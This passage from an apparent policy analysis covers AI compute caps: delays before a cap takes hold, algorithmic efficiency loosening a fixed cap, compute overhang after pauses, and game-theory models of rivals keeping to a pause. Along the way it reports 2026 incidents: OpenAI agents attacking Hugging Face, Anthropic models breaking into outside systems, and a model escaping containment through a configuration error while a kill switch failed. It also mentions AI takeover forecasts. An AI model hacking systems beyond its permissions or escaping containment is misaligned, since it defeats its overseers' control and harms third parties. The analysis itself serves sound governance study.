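Progress inside a company may be faster still. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. They concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own work probably caused most of the increase. He adds that the acceleration is much harder to see in released models alone. A regulator who tested only those might therefore use too long a doubling time. If task length really doubled every two months, it would grow sixteenfold during an eight-month delay.

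### How long it took to find out

Incidents in 2026 show how long the early stages can take. OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July, and the company traced the attack to them nine days later. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests, in incidents dating back to April. The Australian government learned in September that Medicare, its public health insurance scheme, had been accessed in June.

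The table applies the formula to these delays and to the time METR took for two assessments. The lower figure is based on an assumed doubling time for task length of four months, and the higher figure is based on one of 89 days.

| What took time | Delay | Growth in task length meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing the Hugging Face attack | 9 days | 5–7% |
| METR's access for testing Claude Opus 5.5 | About 2 weeks | 8–12% |
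| METR's assessment of Anthropic, from start to publication | 12 weeks | 62–94% |
| Telling Australia about the Medicare access | About 3 months | 68–103% |
| Disclosing Anthropic's incidents from April | 3 to 4 months | 68–155% |

Nine days would hardly matter to a cap, but the victim helped OpenAI by noticing the attack and announcing it. Other incidents took longer to emerge. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

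The two METR assessments show a tradeoff between speed and depth. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days and called the result preliminary. The study of research at Anthropic went much deeper, but METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and published it a week later. A model released when that work began would have been about twelve weeks old by the time outsiders could read the result.

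Publication doesn't guarantee agreement either. Anthropic used its right to redact confidential information to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). METR (2026) also needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its summary for GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies have legitimate secrets, but a rival or a foreign government won't readily stop work because of evidence it can't see. A cap would take hold faster if the assessors could show all parties the full evidence confidentially, or if the parties had agreed beforehand to accept the assessors' conclusions.

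### How quickly companies stopped

Once a company decides to stop, it can do so quickly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's stronger models whenever they use tools during tests or reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after the system spots something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much compute as the activity it watches.

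Right after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It allowed some of this work again fairly soon under tighter controls, then reviewed the rest case by case. Its two-week training pause, announced on 18 August, covered reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, while smaller ones continued.

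On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing, so it stopped on the day of the incident. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed during the shutdown. Before restarting, OpenAI improved its shutdown systems and had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the offline environments it has since built.

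Anthropic also held back some work in July and August. According to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The pause on the environments seems to have been temporary, but it is less clear when the evaluations resumed.

OpenAI's pauses have ended, and in early December thezvi's *AI #197* described its GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. Anthropic is still holding off on its next pre-training run until January. Even if the September pause had stopped all progress, it would have delayed only 6 to 9 percent of growth in task length.

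These pauses tested the last stage under easy conditions, because the companies chose them, set their scope and could end them at any time. A company that receives an order may dispute the measurement, ask a court to suspend the order or argue that a particular run falls outside it. The pauses do show that switching off training is technically quick. Most of the eight months in the example would be spent measuring the model and reaching agreement.

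### How long other limits took

#### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Its first limit, a freeze on consumption at 1986 levels, began in July 1989, 15 years after the warning and nearly 22 months after the signing. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow about fortyfold in those 22 months.

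The protocol then became much faster to tighten. Its members can lower the limits on gases it already covers by a two-thirds vote, without ratifying a new treaty, and the change binds every member about six months later. The length of tasks AI can complete would still almost triple in that time, but the example shows that a standing agreement can save a lot of time.

#### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without specific rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators agreed on such rules in December 2023, after ChatGPT had made these models famous. The rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

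METR measured a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, a leading model when the negotiators reached their deal. For GPT-5, which came out in the month the duties took effect, it measured 214 minutes, about 60 times as long. Part of the increase fell in the range that Fithian found relatively easy, but a trigger level that seemed cautious in 2023 would still have been far out of date by then.

#### The central Arctic fishing ban

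The five countries around the central Arctic Ocean declared in July 2015 that they would keep their own commercial fishing boats out of its international waters. They then negotiated a binding ban with China, the European Union, Iceland, Japan and South Korea. All ten signed it in October 2018, and it took effect in June 2021.

Six years is even longer than the Montreal Protocol took from the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 to the first freeze. But the delay did little harm because no commercial fishing had begun. The ban also applies without a trigger. It lasts for an initial 16 years, and the parties would have to agree on rules for managing the fish before they opened the area.

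#### A treaty in three months

In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. It took effect on 10 October. The negotiators had years of earlier talks to build on, and they left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Governments might reach an AI agreement just as quickly if they limited it to what they could already check. At present they could probably check large data centres and the chips in them, but not the methods that researchers use.

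### When to start

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already order American companies to slow down, with essentially no further preparation. Some of the group's proposals might still need an act of Congress, for example if a new agency carried out compulsory audits.

An international pause would take longer to arrange. At least two governments would have to agree on the rule and on who checks it, and each would want stronger proof that the other was complying. Without preparation, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while. They could impose a strict limit quickly, and their data centres could keep serving customers, if they had already installed equipment that restricts the chips to running existing models.

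According to Al Ramiah and colleagues, a global "pause button" would require limits built into chips or data centres, government records of where chips are and who uses them, and laws authorising the restrictions. The plan is liable to fail if any of these is missing. The button doesn't exist yet because some of the hardware isn't ready for use.

A domestic pause is quicker to start but can't last as long. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks catching up would take about a year, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. If Washington used a domestic pause to gain time for a treaty that took eight months to set up, a one-year pause would be long enough, but a six-month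 pause would not.

There is a reasonable case for waiting until the Automated Coder milestone to slow down. Slowing down earlier mostly delays that milestone and adds less time to the period after it. If most of the danger comes in that later period, the United States might do better to save its lead until then.

The AI Futures Project nevertheless warns against planning to wait for the milestone. A government might change its mind before it is reached, and the parties may recognise it too late. An earlier start would set a precedent and give auditors practice. It could even preserve the American lead if companies used the time to improve their security, because at present China might steal a very capable model soon after an American company trains it.

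Some of the group's members think aggressive slowing today would clearly do good, while others expect little or no benefit. They all support trying out a moderate version immediately. Scher and colleagues also see reason to act soon, because checking gets harder as chips spread and more companies learn to make them.

The case for preparing now is stronger than the case for slowing down now, because preparation shortens the delay no matter when the danger arrives, while the value of slowing down early depends on how much time is left.

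### How much time there may be

If the cap takes effect eight months after it is triggered, it must be triggered at least eight months before the danger arrives. If the danger is less than eight months away, the trigger has to be set below the level that models have already reached.

On the fastest forecasts, that may be the situation now. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that after METR's study of Anthropic, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. The deadline for triggering a cap with an eight-month delay would then fall between two months before his prediction and four months after it.

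thezvi himself gives a somewhat less than even chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, which is lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. He would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless somebody slows development down. If the danger arrived at the end of 2028, the trigger would have to go off by about April of that year. If the danger came only with the latest of the AI Futures Project's median dates for the Automated Coder, 2030, governments would have more than two years to prepare.

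Some forecasts have already proved too slow. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance that it would be under 40. Within two months, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 made her forecast seem much too low, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). That estimate was very uncertain, with a central figure of 12 hours and a range from 5.3 to 66.

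The main evidence for more time comes from AI's performance in ordinary research. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's tasks are tidier than real work, so results on them overstate what AI can do. He calculates that from June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 percent of the time in the company's internal work grew far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

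The gap is visible in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. METR, by contrast, had credited a model released in February with completing half of its 12-hour tasks. If the danger depends on AI doing research on its own, Naam's measure is closer to that danger than METR's.

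But the same figures show fast progress. In March the agents completed only 23 percent of the shorter tasks and 13 percent of the longer ones. OpenAI also warns that its staff may give agents different work as the models improve. If that work is harder, the success rate will understate their improvement. Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt that AI will do a month of research unaided next year, but it is not a safe basis for a trigger that assumes AI won't.

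### A cap from the first day

A cap could instead apply as soon as governments have set it up, without waiting for a trigger. They would still have to negotiate it and prepare inspections, but nobody would have to prove afterwards that a model had reached a certain level. The parties could also argue about evidence while models were weaker.

Stopping progress today would give up more if the danger is far away. Suppose the danger would arrive in four years. A triggered cap with an eight-month delay could leave development free for the next 40 months, while a cap that stopped progress today would give up everything developers could safely have achieved in that time, including better medicines. If the danger would arrive in six months, the same triggered cap would take hold two months too late, even if it were triggered today.

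The second mistake is worse if the catastrophe is permanent, since governments can raise a cap that proves too strict. But 40 months is long enough for elections to replace many of the leaders who signed it, and a cap that seems pointless in its second year may not survive to the fourth. Doubtful governments that would sign a conditional treaty might also refuse an unconditional one.

Governments could apply mild limits now and keep the strict cap for a trigger. They could start with the AI Futures Project's rule, which would require each company to spend 5 to 20 percent of its compute on published safety research. This would slow development only a little, but it would put auditors inside the companies before anyone needed quick measurements from them.

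Suppose the auditors in the opening example could measure a new model in two weeks instead of three months, and a reading above the trigger started the cap automatically. With a month before the first test and two weeks for the order and shutdown, the total delay would fall from eight months to two. At a four-month doubling time, the trigger for a danger level of 160 hours could then be set at about 113 hours instead of 40.

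## How a compute cap loosens and what follows when it is lifted

A compute cap that never changes still allows stronger AI every year, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. This algorithmic progress includes better model designs and training data, and code that makes fuller use of the chips. A limit on capability would not loosen this way, but most proposals limit compute because it is easier to measure.

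### How long a fixed limit lasts

Let C_cap be the largest training run the rule allows, and C_danger the size of run that would produce dangerous AI with the methods known when the cap starts. If the compute required for a given capability falls by a factor of a each year, a run at the cap becomes dangerous after

t = ln(C_danger/C_cap) / ln(a)

years. Suppose the danger begins at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and governments adopt the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, which is 500 times lower.

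| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until a run at the cap is dangerous | Extra time from a cap ten times lower |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.7 years | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 3.5 years | 1.3 years |
| 16 times | 2.2 years | 10 months |
| 60 times | 1.5 years | 7 months |
| 2 percent, as for fishing boats | 314 years | 116 years |

A compute cap that isn't adjusted for better algorithms will loosen enough to matter within a few years at most, and a much stricter cap at the start doesn't add many more. The same mistake in fisheries, not adjusting limits for better boats, takes decades to matter.

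The lowest of the AI rates is the best established. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues compared more than 200 results from language models between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly 3 times a year. Their 95 percent interval was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a gain of between 5.3 and 1.8 times a year. A 2025 study that Ho also led compared models across many benchmarks and estimated a gain of about 6 times a year.

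The two highest rates come from a single analysis posted in December 2025 by Aaron Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty. He looked at models from 2023 to 2025, included improvements made after the main training run, and tracked the least compute anyone had used to reach each level of a benchmark index. The median gain across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his own judgment was 60-fold. Scher warned that the analysis was quick and might contain major mistakes. He expected a gain of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. The cap in the example would last nine years at the bottom of that interval and 14 months at the top.

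### Catching up is easier than leading

Scher's rates measure how fast developers catch up with a level that somebody has already reached. Developers who are catching up can skip experiments that failed elsewhere, copy published methods and train on the stronger model's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. It guesses that OpenAI used ten times as much for o1, the model R1 followed, but calls that figure speculative. A team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

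The right rate for the formula depends on whether anyone built a dangerous model before the cap began. If somebody did, others could copy it with less and less compute, at something like the catching-up rate. If nobody did, developers would have nothing to copy and would probably progress more slowly towards a dangerous model, so an early cap should also last longer.

Another reason to expect slower loosening is that some inventions save more compute in larger training runs. Epoch AI gives the transformer as an example. Past gains came while training runs were growing enormously. A cap would stop that growth, so the same kind of invention might save less compute.

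### Would the cap slow the algorithms too?

Researchers use compute to test their ideas, so a strict enough cap might slow algorithmic progress as well as training. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested how strict the cap would have to be. He catalogued 36 innovations in pre-training, the main stage of training, that went into two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or into the earlier models they were based on. He used the original paper on each innovation to estimate the total FLOP of its experiments and the combined speed of the chips.

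Some famous ideas took very little compute to develop. The experiments in the transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these nine still required many chips at once. ZeRO, which spreads a model's training over many chips, took a negligible amount of FLOP but used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

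Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and a cap of eight H100s, the number in a typical server, would each have allowed about half of them. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

These limits are extremely tight. GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, a fifth of the size at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring training runs. Barnett's limit also covers the combined compute of all the experiments behind an innovation, whereas most proposed caps apply to each run separately. Most of this research could have gone ahead without permission under the draft treaty's compute limits.

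But losing half the innovations would matter more than the conclusion suggests. If each contributed equally, a gain of 3 times a year would shrink to √3, or about 1.7, times a year, and the cap in the example would last more than 11 years instead of 5.7. Nobody knows whether the half that took more compute to develop contributes more or less than the other half, because the study counts innovations but doesn't measure how much compute each one saved.

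The study may well exaggerate the effect of a cap, because researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments, stop the unpromising ones sooner and look for ideas that take little compute to test. But there are also good reasons to think it understates the effect. The papers report mainly the experiments that worked, and somebody often has to repeat those at a larger scale before a company will rely on them. The sample also leaves out whatever the companies keep secret. Epoch AI reports that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, which they would hardly do if eight chips were enough.

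Compute requirements are also rising. Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the total used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, Barnett expects the median to reach 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s by 2028. A cap near those levels might then slow research noticeably, although it would have done little to stop the innovations in his catalogue.

### More capability without more training

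Developers can also get more from a trained model by letting it reason for longer, having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer, or running thousands of copies that divide up the work. None of this counts towards a limit on training compute, and it gets cheaper as companies acquire more chips. If this extra computing were worth a tenfold increase in training compute, the margin in the example would shrink from 500 to 50. At a rate of 3 times a year, the cap would then last 3.6 years instead of 5.7.

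A developer could also get more out of a limited amount of compute by training a new model on the answers of a stronger one built before the cap. Epoch AI estimates, from rather patchy evidence, that this can cut the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, and by more on narrow ones. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, a model with 32 billion weights scored 62 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 72 percent for R1 itself. One with 1.5 billion weights scored 34 percent. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match its broad abilities.

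A one-off fivefold saving in compute would shorten the cap's life by about a year and a half if efficiency improves 3 times a year. Adding that saving to the higher rates would be double counting, because many of the models Scher looked at had probably already learned from stronger ones.

### What builds up during a pause

A cap may also end, either because the parties decide that AI has become safe enough or because their agreement collapses. When an AI pause ends, developers may find more chips than before, much as a fleet finds more fish when a closed fishery reopens. The extra chips would make the next stage of the race faster.

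In *Agreements Have a Clock*, compute keeps doubling every six months during a pause, so a two-year pause would end with 16 times as much compute. Under Gan's square-root rule for research speed, developers would then resume research at four times their earlier speed.

The table shows the results of the model's equations for pauses that start at the Automated Coder and end with companies back at full speed. The last column gives Gan's results for two rival countries that pause together and continue safety research.

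| Pause | Compute at the end | Takeoff period afterwards | Delay to the most advanced AI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 18 months | None | 80% |
| 1 year | 4 times | 11 months | 5 months | 27% |
| 2 years | 16 times | 6.5 months | 12.5 months | 7% |
| 3 years | 64 times | 3.6 months | 21.6 months | 2.3% |
| 4 years | 256 times | 1.9 months | 32 months | 1.5% |

The accumulated chips thus cancel almost half of a two-year pause. In the model, most of the danger comes in the second half of the advance, which takes about six weeks instead of three months.

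In the model, safety research more than makes up for this. A year of it at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A two-year pause delays the most advanced AI by 12.5 months, so the danger at that point is about a third of what it would have been without the pause. If companies also move the compute they would have used for capability research into safety, the danger falls to about 3 percent of that no-pause level.

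But Gan's model doesn't count speed itself as a danger. Each step to a stronger AI carries the same risk whether it takes a year or a week, apart from what safety researchers learn in the meantime. In reality, people would have less time to notice and stop problems. On the figures above, a faster takeoff would have to make each step about three times as dangerous to cancel the benefit of ordinary safety research, and about thirty times as dangerous to cancel the benefit of the larger effort. It seems possible that speed would cancel the first benefit, but cancelling the second would require safety research to be much less useful than Gan assumes, or speed to be extremely harmful.

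The low percentages also assume that the first country to build the most advanced AI ends the danger from the other country's programme. If the other country, with weaker safety research, also finishes, the chance of catastrophe after a two-year pause is 79 percent instead of 7. A pause therefore helps much less if the countries haven't agreed on what happens afterwards.

#### How large would the overhang be?

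Compute may grow more slowly than Gan assumes. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute grows about 2.2 times a year, and AI 2027's 2025 *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's total would grow 2.25 times a year until the end of 2027. At that pace, compute would grow about fivefold in two years, and research capacity would slightly more than double. Epoch AI also expects each tenfold increase in scale to add about a year to the time between starting a project and using it. A pause might also reduce demand for chips, although companies would still want them to serve customers.

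The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* involves a much larger build-up. In it, the United States and China agree to prevent AI from rapidly improving itself but keep building data centres so that AI can become more capable in safer ways. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that compute in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes a runaway advance about five times as fast. If the agreement broke down in 2033, the advance would therefore be 25 times as fast as if there had been no agreement, and a process that would have taken a year would take two weeks. In 2040 it would be about 600 times as fast, and the same process would take less than a day. Using Gan's square root instead, the advance would be 10 times as fast in 2033 and 100 times as fast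 in 2040, and the process would take about five weeks and four days respectively.

Unused methods would accumulate as well. In the scenario, companies are allowed to study new algorithms if they publish them, and an international body decides which ones are too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the agreement could adopt the forbidden ones at once. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year during a two-year pause, and compute grew 16-fold in total, the combined gain would equal a 144-fold increase in compute with the old methods.

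Whether this makes a pause a bad bet depends on how dangerous AI would be without one. Forethought points out that someone who thinks disaster is 99 percent likely has little to lose from a faster race later. But if the risk is 10 percent, mainly because a shortage of compute would have prevented a runaway advance, a pause that removes the shortage and then collapses could make that advance possible.

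The AI Futures Project considers this problem less important for a US-only pause, which would have to be short. An international pause could last far longer, so it would need a plan for the chips.

### Lowering the limit or slowing the research

The simplest response to better algorithms is to lower the limit by the same factor every year. If algorithms become 3 times more efficient each year, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 after five years. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect, and would require only a few governments to approve a change. Regulators would still have to estimate the rate of improvement, and they could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

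Lowering the limit also does little good once it falls below what unmonitored chips can perform. The 16 H100s that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored could perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year at 40 percent of their peak speed. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a run of that size would match the dangerous one in the example after about seven years. If it grew 16-fold each year, that would take less than three. Governments probably couldn't find such runs after that, even if they banned them. *Introducing Plan A* argues that agreements between rivals become impossible once university-grade hardware is enough to train dangerous AI, since anyone could be hiding a few machines.

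Slowing research would gain more time than lowering the cap. If the yearly gain fell from 3 times to 1.5, the original cap in the example would last 15 years. If the gain stayed at 3 times, a cap a thousand times lower would last only 12. This is why Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to check. They would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to find violations.

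Such a ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on large data centres. Barnett's catalogue shows that many useful ideas can be tested on a single server, and some require little more than mathematical work. Governments could probably discourage large companies from organising work on forbidden methods, because many employees would know about it. Stopping every small group would require intrusive surveillance, and even then somebody might publish the idea anonymously. Research restrictions might keep a cap effective for several more years, but not permanently.

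### Limiting the supply of chips

If nobody builds more chips during a pause, there will be no new hardware to speed up the race afterwards. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China should be able to control the supply together, because only a few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them. They could ban new factories and data centres or allow slower growth. If compute doubled every year instead of every six months, it would grow fourfold during a two-year pause instead of sixteenfold.

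Forethought leans towards a ban at first, with AI becoming more capable slowly through better software. Its best argument is that a ban is easier to reverse than a build-up. Governments can build more compute later if they find they need it, though this takes time. If they have already built too much, they would have to destroy data centres and factories worth enormous sums, and the people who own or use them would resist.

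But more compute may be the safer way to make AI more capable. A developer with plenty of compute can use large models that write out their reasoning in readable text, while one short of compute may prefer smaller models that reason in internal codes, which are harder to supervise. Software also leaks more easily than hardware, and a secret project could use a stolen algorithm at once. Forethought suggests favouring algorithms that work well only with huge amounts of compute, or designing chips and software for each other, so that a small secret project would gain little from stolen software.

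A ban on AI chips might also push developers towards consumer hardware, such as gaming graphics cards. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that, under Plan A, governments would act if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level. They would cap production with tradable permits, redesign the chips so that people couldn't use them to train AI, or both.

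A chip limit doesn't restrict algorithmic progress, so it can't keep a fixed cap from loosening. It would mainly make the end of the cap less abrupt. For a pause of a year or two, that benefit seems smaller than the harm to ordinary users of AI, but for a pause of ten years it may be essential.

### Releasing the cap gradually

Governments could also keep the chips and control how quickly developers return them to frontier research. Suppose companies used half their compute for capability research before a two-year pause and have 16 times as much compute afterwards. A regulator who wanted them to resume at their old speed would limit that research to about 3 percent of their compute. If total compute kept growing at the same rate, the share would have to halve every six months to keep the amount of research compute constant. Companies could use the rest to serve customers, who would have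 a strong interest in keeping it.

Under the plan described in *Introducing Plan A*, both countries would raise a common ceiling on AI capability in steps, at the same time and rate, from the early 2030s. They would stop again in the mid-2030s, when AIs are at about the level of the best human experts, and use those AIs to work on safety for years before going further. Neither country would have to let the other go first, and they could pause at any step if something went wrong.

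The parties would have to measure capability well enough to know when they had reached each step, and METR's recent difficulties suggest this will be hard. They would also have to keep agreeing for a long time. The American and Russian treaties limiting strategic nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted less than three years before the United States left it. A very slow release is therefore risky, because the agreement may collapse before most of the accumulated compute has been released.

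### Agreeing to destroy the new compute

As a drastic safeguard, Plan A would let the United States and China destroy each other's new compute if their agreement broke down, so that any race would start again with roughly the old amount. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, explains why in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If the two countries were about a year from superintelligence when they made an agreement in 2029, they might be only a month away by 2033, simply because they had built more data centres.

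One method is to build chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country. In case somebody finds a way around the codes, the countries could also put their new data centres within each other's reach, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Kokotajlo hopes that seizing or destroying a data centre there would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at one near Washington.

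The plan has to work very quickly. Forethought warns that if a runaway advance would take only days, a cheating country might finish before anyone detected the cheating. It could also copy its best models and methods to a safe place while its rival was still deciding how to respond, or send troops to defend its data centres.

The rival might also decide against destroying the cheat's data centres, because it would probably lose its own in return. In nuclear deterrence, each side likewise holds back because attacking would bring its own destruction. To prevent quick rebuilding, the rival would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could build more of them, which by then might make up most of the economy.

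China would have another reason to hesitate, because punishing American cheating would leave it further behind. Under Plan A, each country stores some chips where the other can't destroy them, in proportion to what it owned before the agreement. Forethought calculates that China would have about half as much compute as the United States in 2040 if nobody destroyed anything, but only a tenth as much after the destruction.

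Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval once the overhang becomes large. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wipe out much of the world's industry. It would also give AI systems control of weapons, although the agreement's main purpose is to keep AI under control.

Even if the destruction worked perfectly, it would not restore the situation before the agreement, because the countries would still know every algorithm published in the meantime. If algorithms had become 3 times as efficient each year between 2029 and 2033, the old chips would provide 81 times as much effective compute as when the agreement began.

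## Whether rivals would join a cap and keep to it

Economic models suggest that developers might keep to a cap out of self-interest if the danger is large enough and each side quickly learns what the other is doing. Nobody would then need to threaten a rival's data centres. Companies in one country can meet these conditions more easily than rival countries can, because their government can make all of them stop.

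### When firms can see each other stop

Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with two firms, each of which notices immediately when the other stops for good. The danger ends once both have stopped.

Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at 50 percent a year, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at 25 percent a year. The hazard starts at 10 percent a year and grows by half every year. A firm whose rival has already stopped would continue until the hazard reached 50 percent, after about four years. If one firm stops at that point, the other sees it and stops too. Both firms stop there because each can do so without letting its rival get ahead.

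These firms would stop without a regulator, but they would stop late. When both advance together, each gains only 25 percent a year, because its rival's progress cancels half of the gain from its own. Both would be better off stopping when the hazard reached 25 percent, after about two years and three months. The chance that a disaster has happened by then is 31 percent, compared with 63 percent after four years. A cap could therefore help even firms that would eventually stop on their own.

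The argument also works for more than two firms, but it depends on firms stopping for good. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted from 11 days to a few weeks. If firms can start again, Fudenberg and Koh expect that the threat of a restart could either prolong the race past the point where it would otherwise end or hold firms to an earlier stop.

The firms in the model also gain safety by stopping. If the AI systems they have already built remain dangerous, a firm faces that danger whether or not it stops. Only the added danger from going further can deter it, so a severe but constant danger would not end the race.

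### Slow news and low trust

If one firm stops and its rival is slow to find out, the rival keeps advancing in the meantime, while the firm that stopped loses profit and is still exposed to the danger. When the average delay is long enough, a firm is never better off stopping first. If each firm then expects the other to race forever, both do, and a disaster is certain eventually. Both could still stop if each expected the other to stop.

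The delay may have to be very long. With the same effects on profit, a constant hazard of 100 percent a year (a 63 percent chance of disaster within the first year) and a discount rate of 10 percent a year on future profits, endless racing sustains itself only if news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. This limit is much shorter when firms are less patient. With a hazard of 55 percent and a discount rate of 50 percent, it is about 14 months.

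When detection is faster than this, firms may still go too far, because each would rather stop second. But stopping second gains a firm little if quick detection means both stop at nearly the same time. As the detection delay shortens, the expected overshoot therefore shrinks roughly in proportion.

Low trust is a more serious problem. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be a reckless type that never stops. With a hazard of 55 percent, a discount rate of 10 percent and news that takes two years on average, both firms race forever unless each believes there is at least a 44 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. If news takes three months, the threshold falls to 19 percent.

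Faster news doesn't always help, though. Suppose the firms have agreed to stop on the same day. Either can keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. If news is slow, waiting for proof means many more months of danger, so each may prefer to stop on time. Faster news can shorten the wait enough that both choose to wait, and then neither stops.

In one of the paper's examples, the hazard is 100 percent a year and each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. The two can stop together on an agreed date if news that one has stopped takes more than about two years and four months to reach the other. If the news takes less time than that but more than seven months, they never stop. If it takes less than seven months, a firm finds it worthwhile to stop first, because a willing rival will soon follow.

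Firms fall into this trap only when they trust each other very little. In the same example, if each firm thinks there is an even chance the other is willing, and news takes two years to arrive, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most about 4 percent. A law that could force a rival to stop would make the rival's willingness matter less, but no such law governs two countries.

### The response window between countries

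In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan studies a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. If the leader halts, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy. With its own research at a constant speed, it catches up after

ln(1 + u)/δ

months, where δ is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, and u is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader halts. If copying closes 13 percent of the gap a month and at first contributes 3.9 times as much as the follower's own research, catching up takes about 12 months, twice the original lead.

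Suppose both countries agree to pause for 36 months and the follower secretly breaks the agreement. The leader's response window is the time it has to discover the breach and restart before the follower overtakes it. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. The follower catches up in 12 months if the breach begins on the first day, but in only 5.74 months if it begins two years later, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

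Whether a country cheats depends on what it expects to gain. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one country advances alone and the other doesn't respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. If inspectors find the breach in time, the other country restarts development and both get 1.0, as if they had raced.

At the start of the pause, inspectors need only a 32 percent chance of finding a breach within the window. Cheating then pays 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying. A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring. If inspectors would make m findings a month on average and the window lasts w months, monitoring deters a breach when

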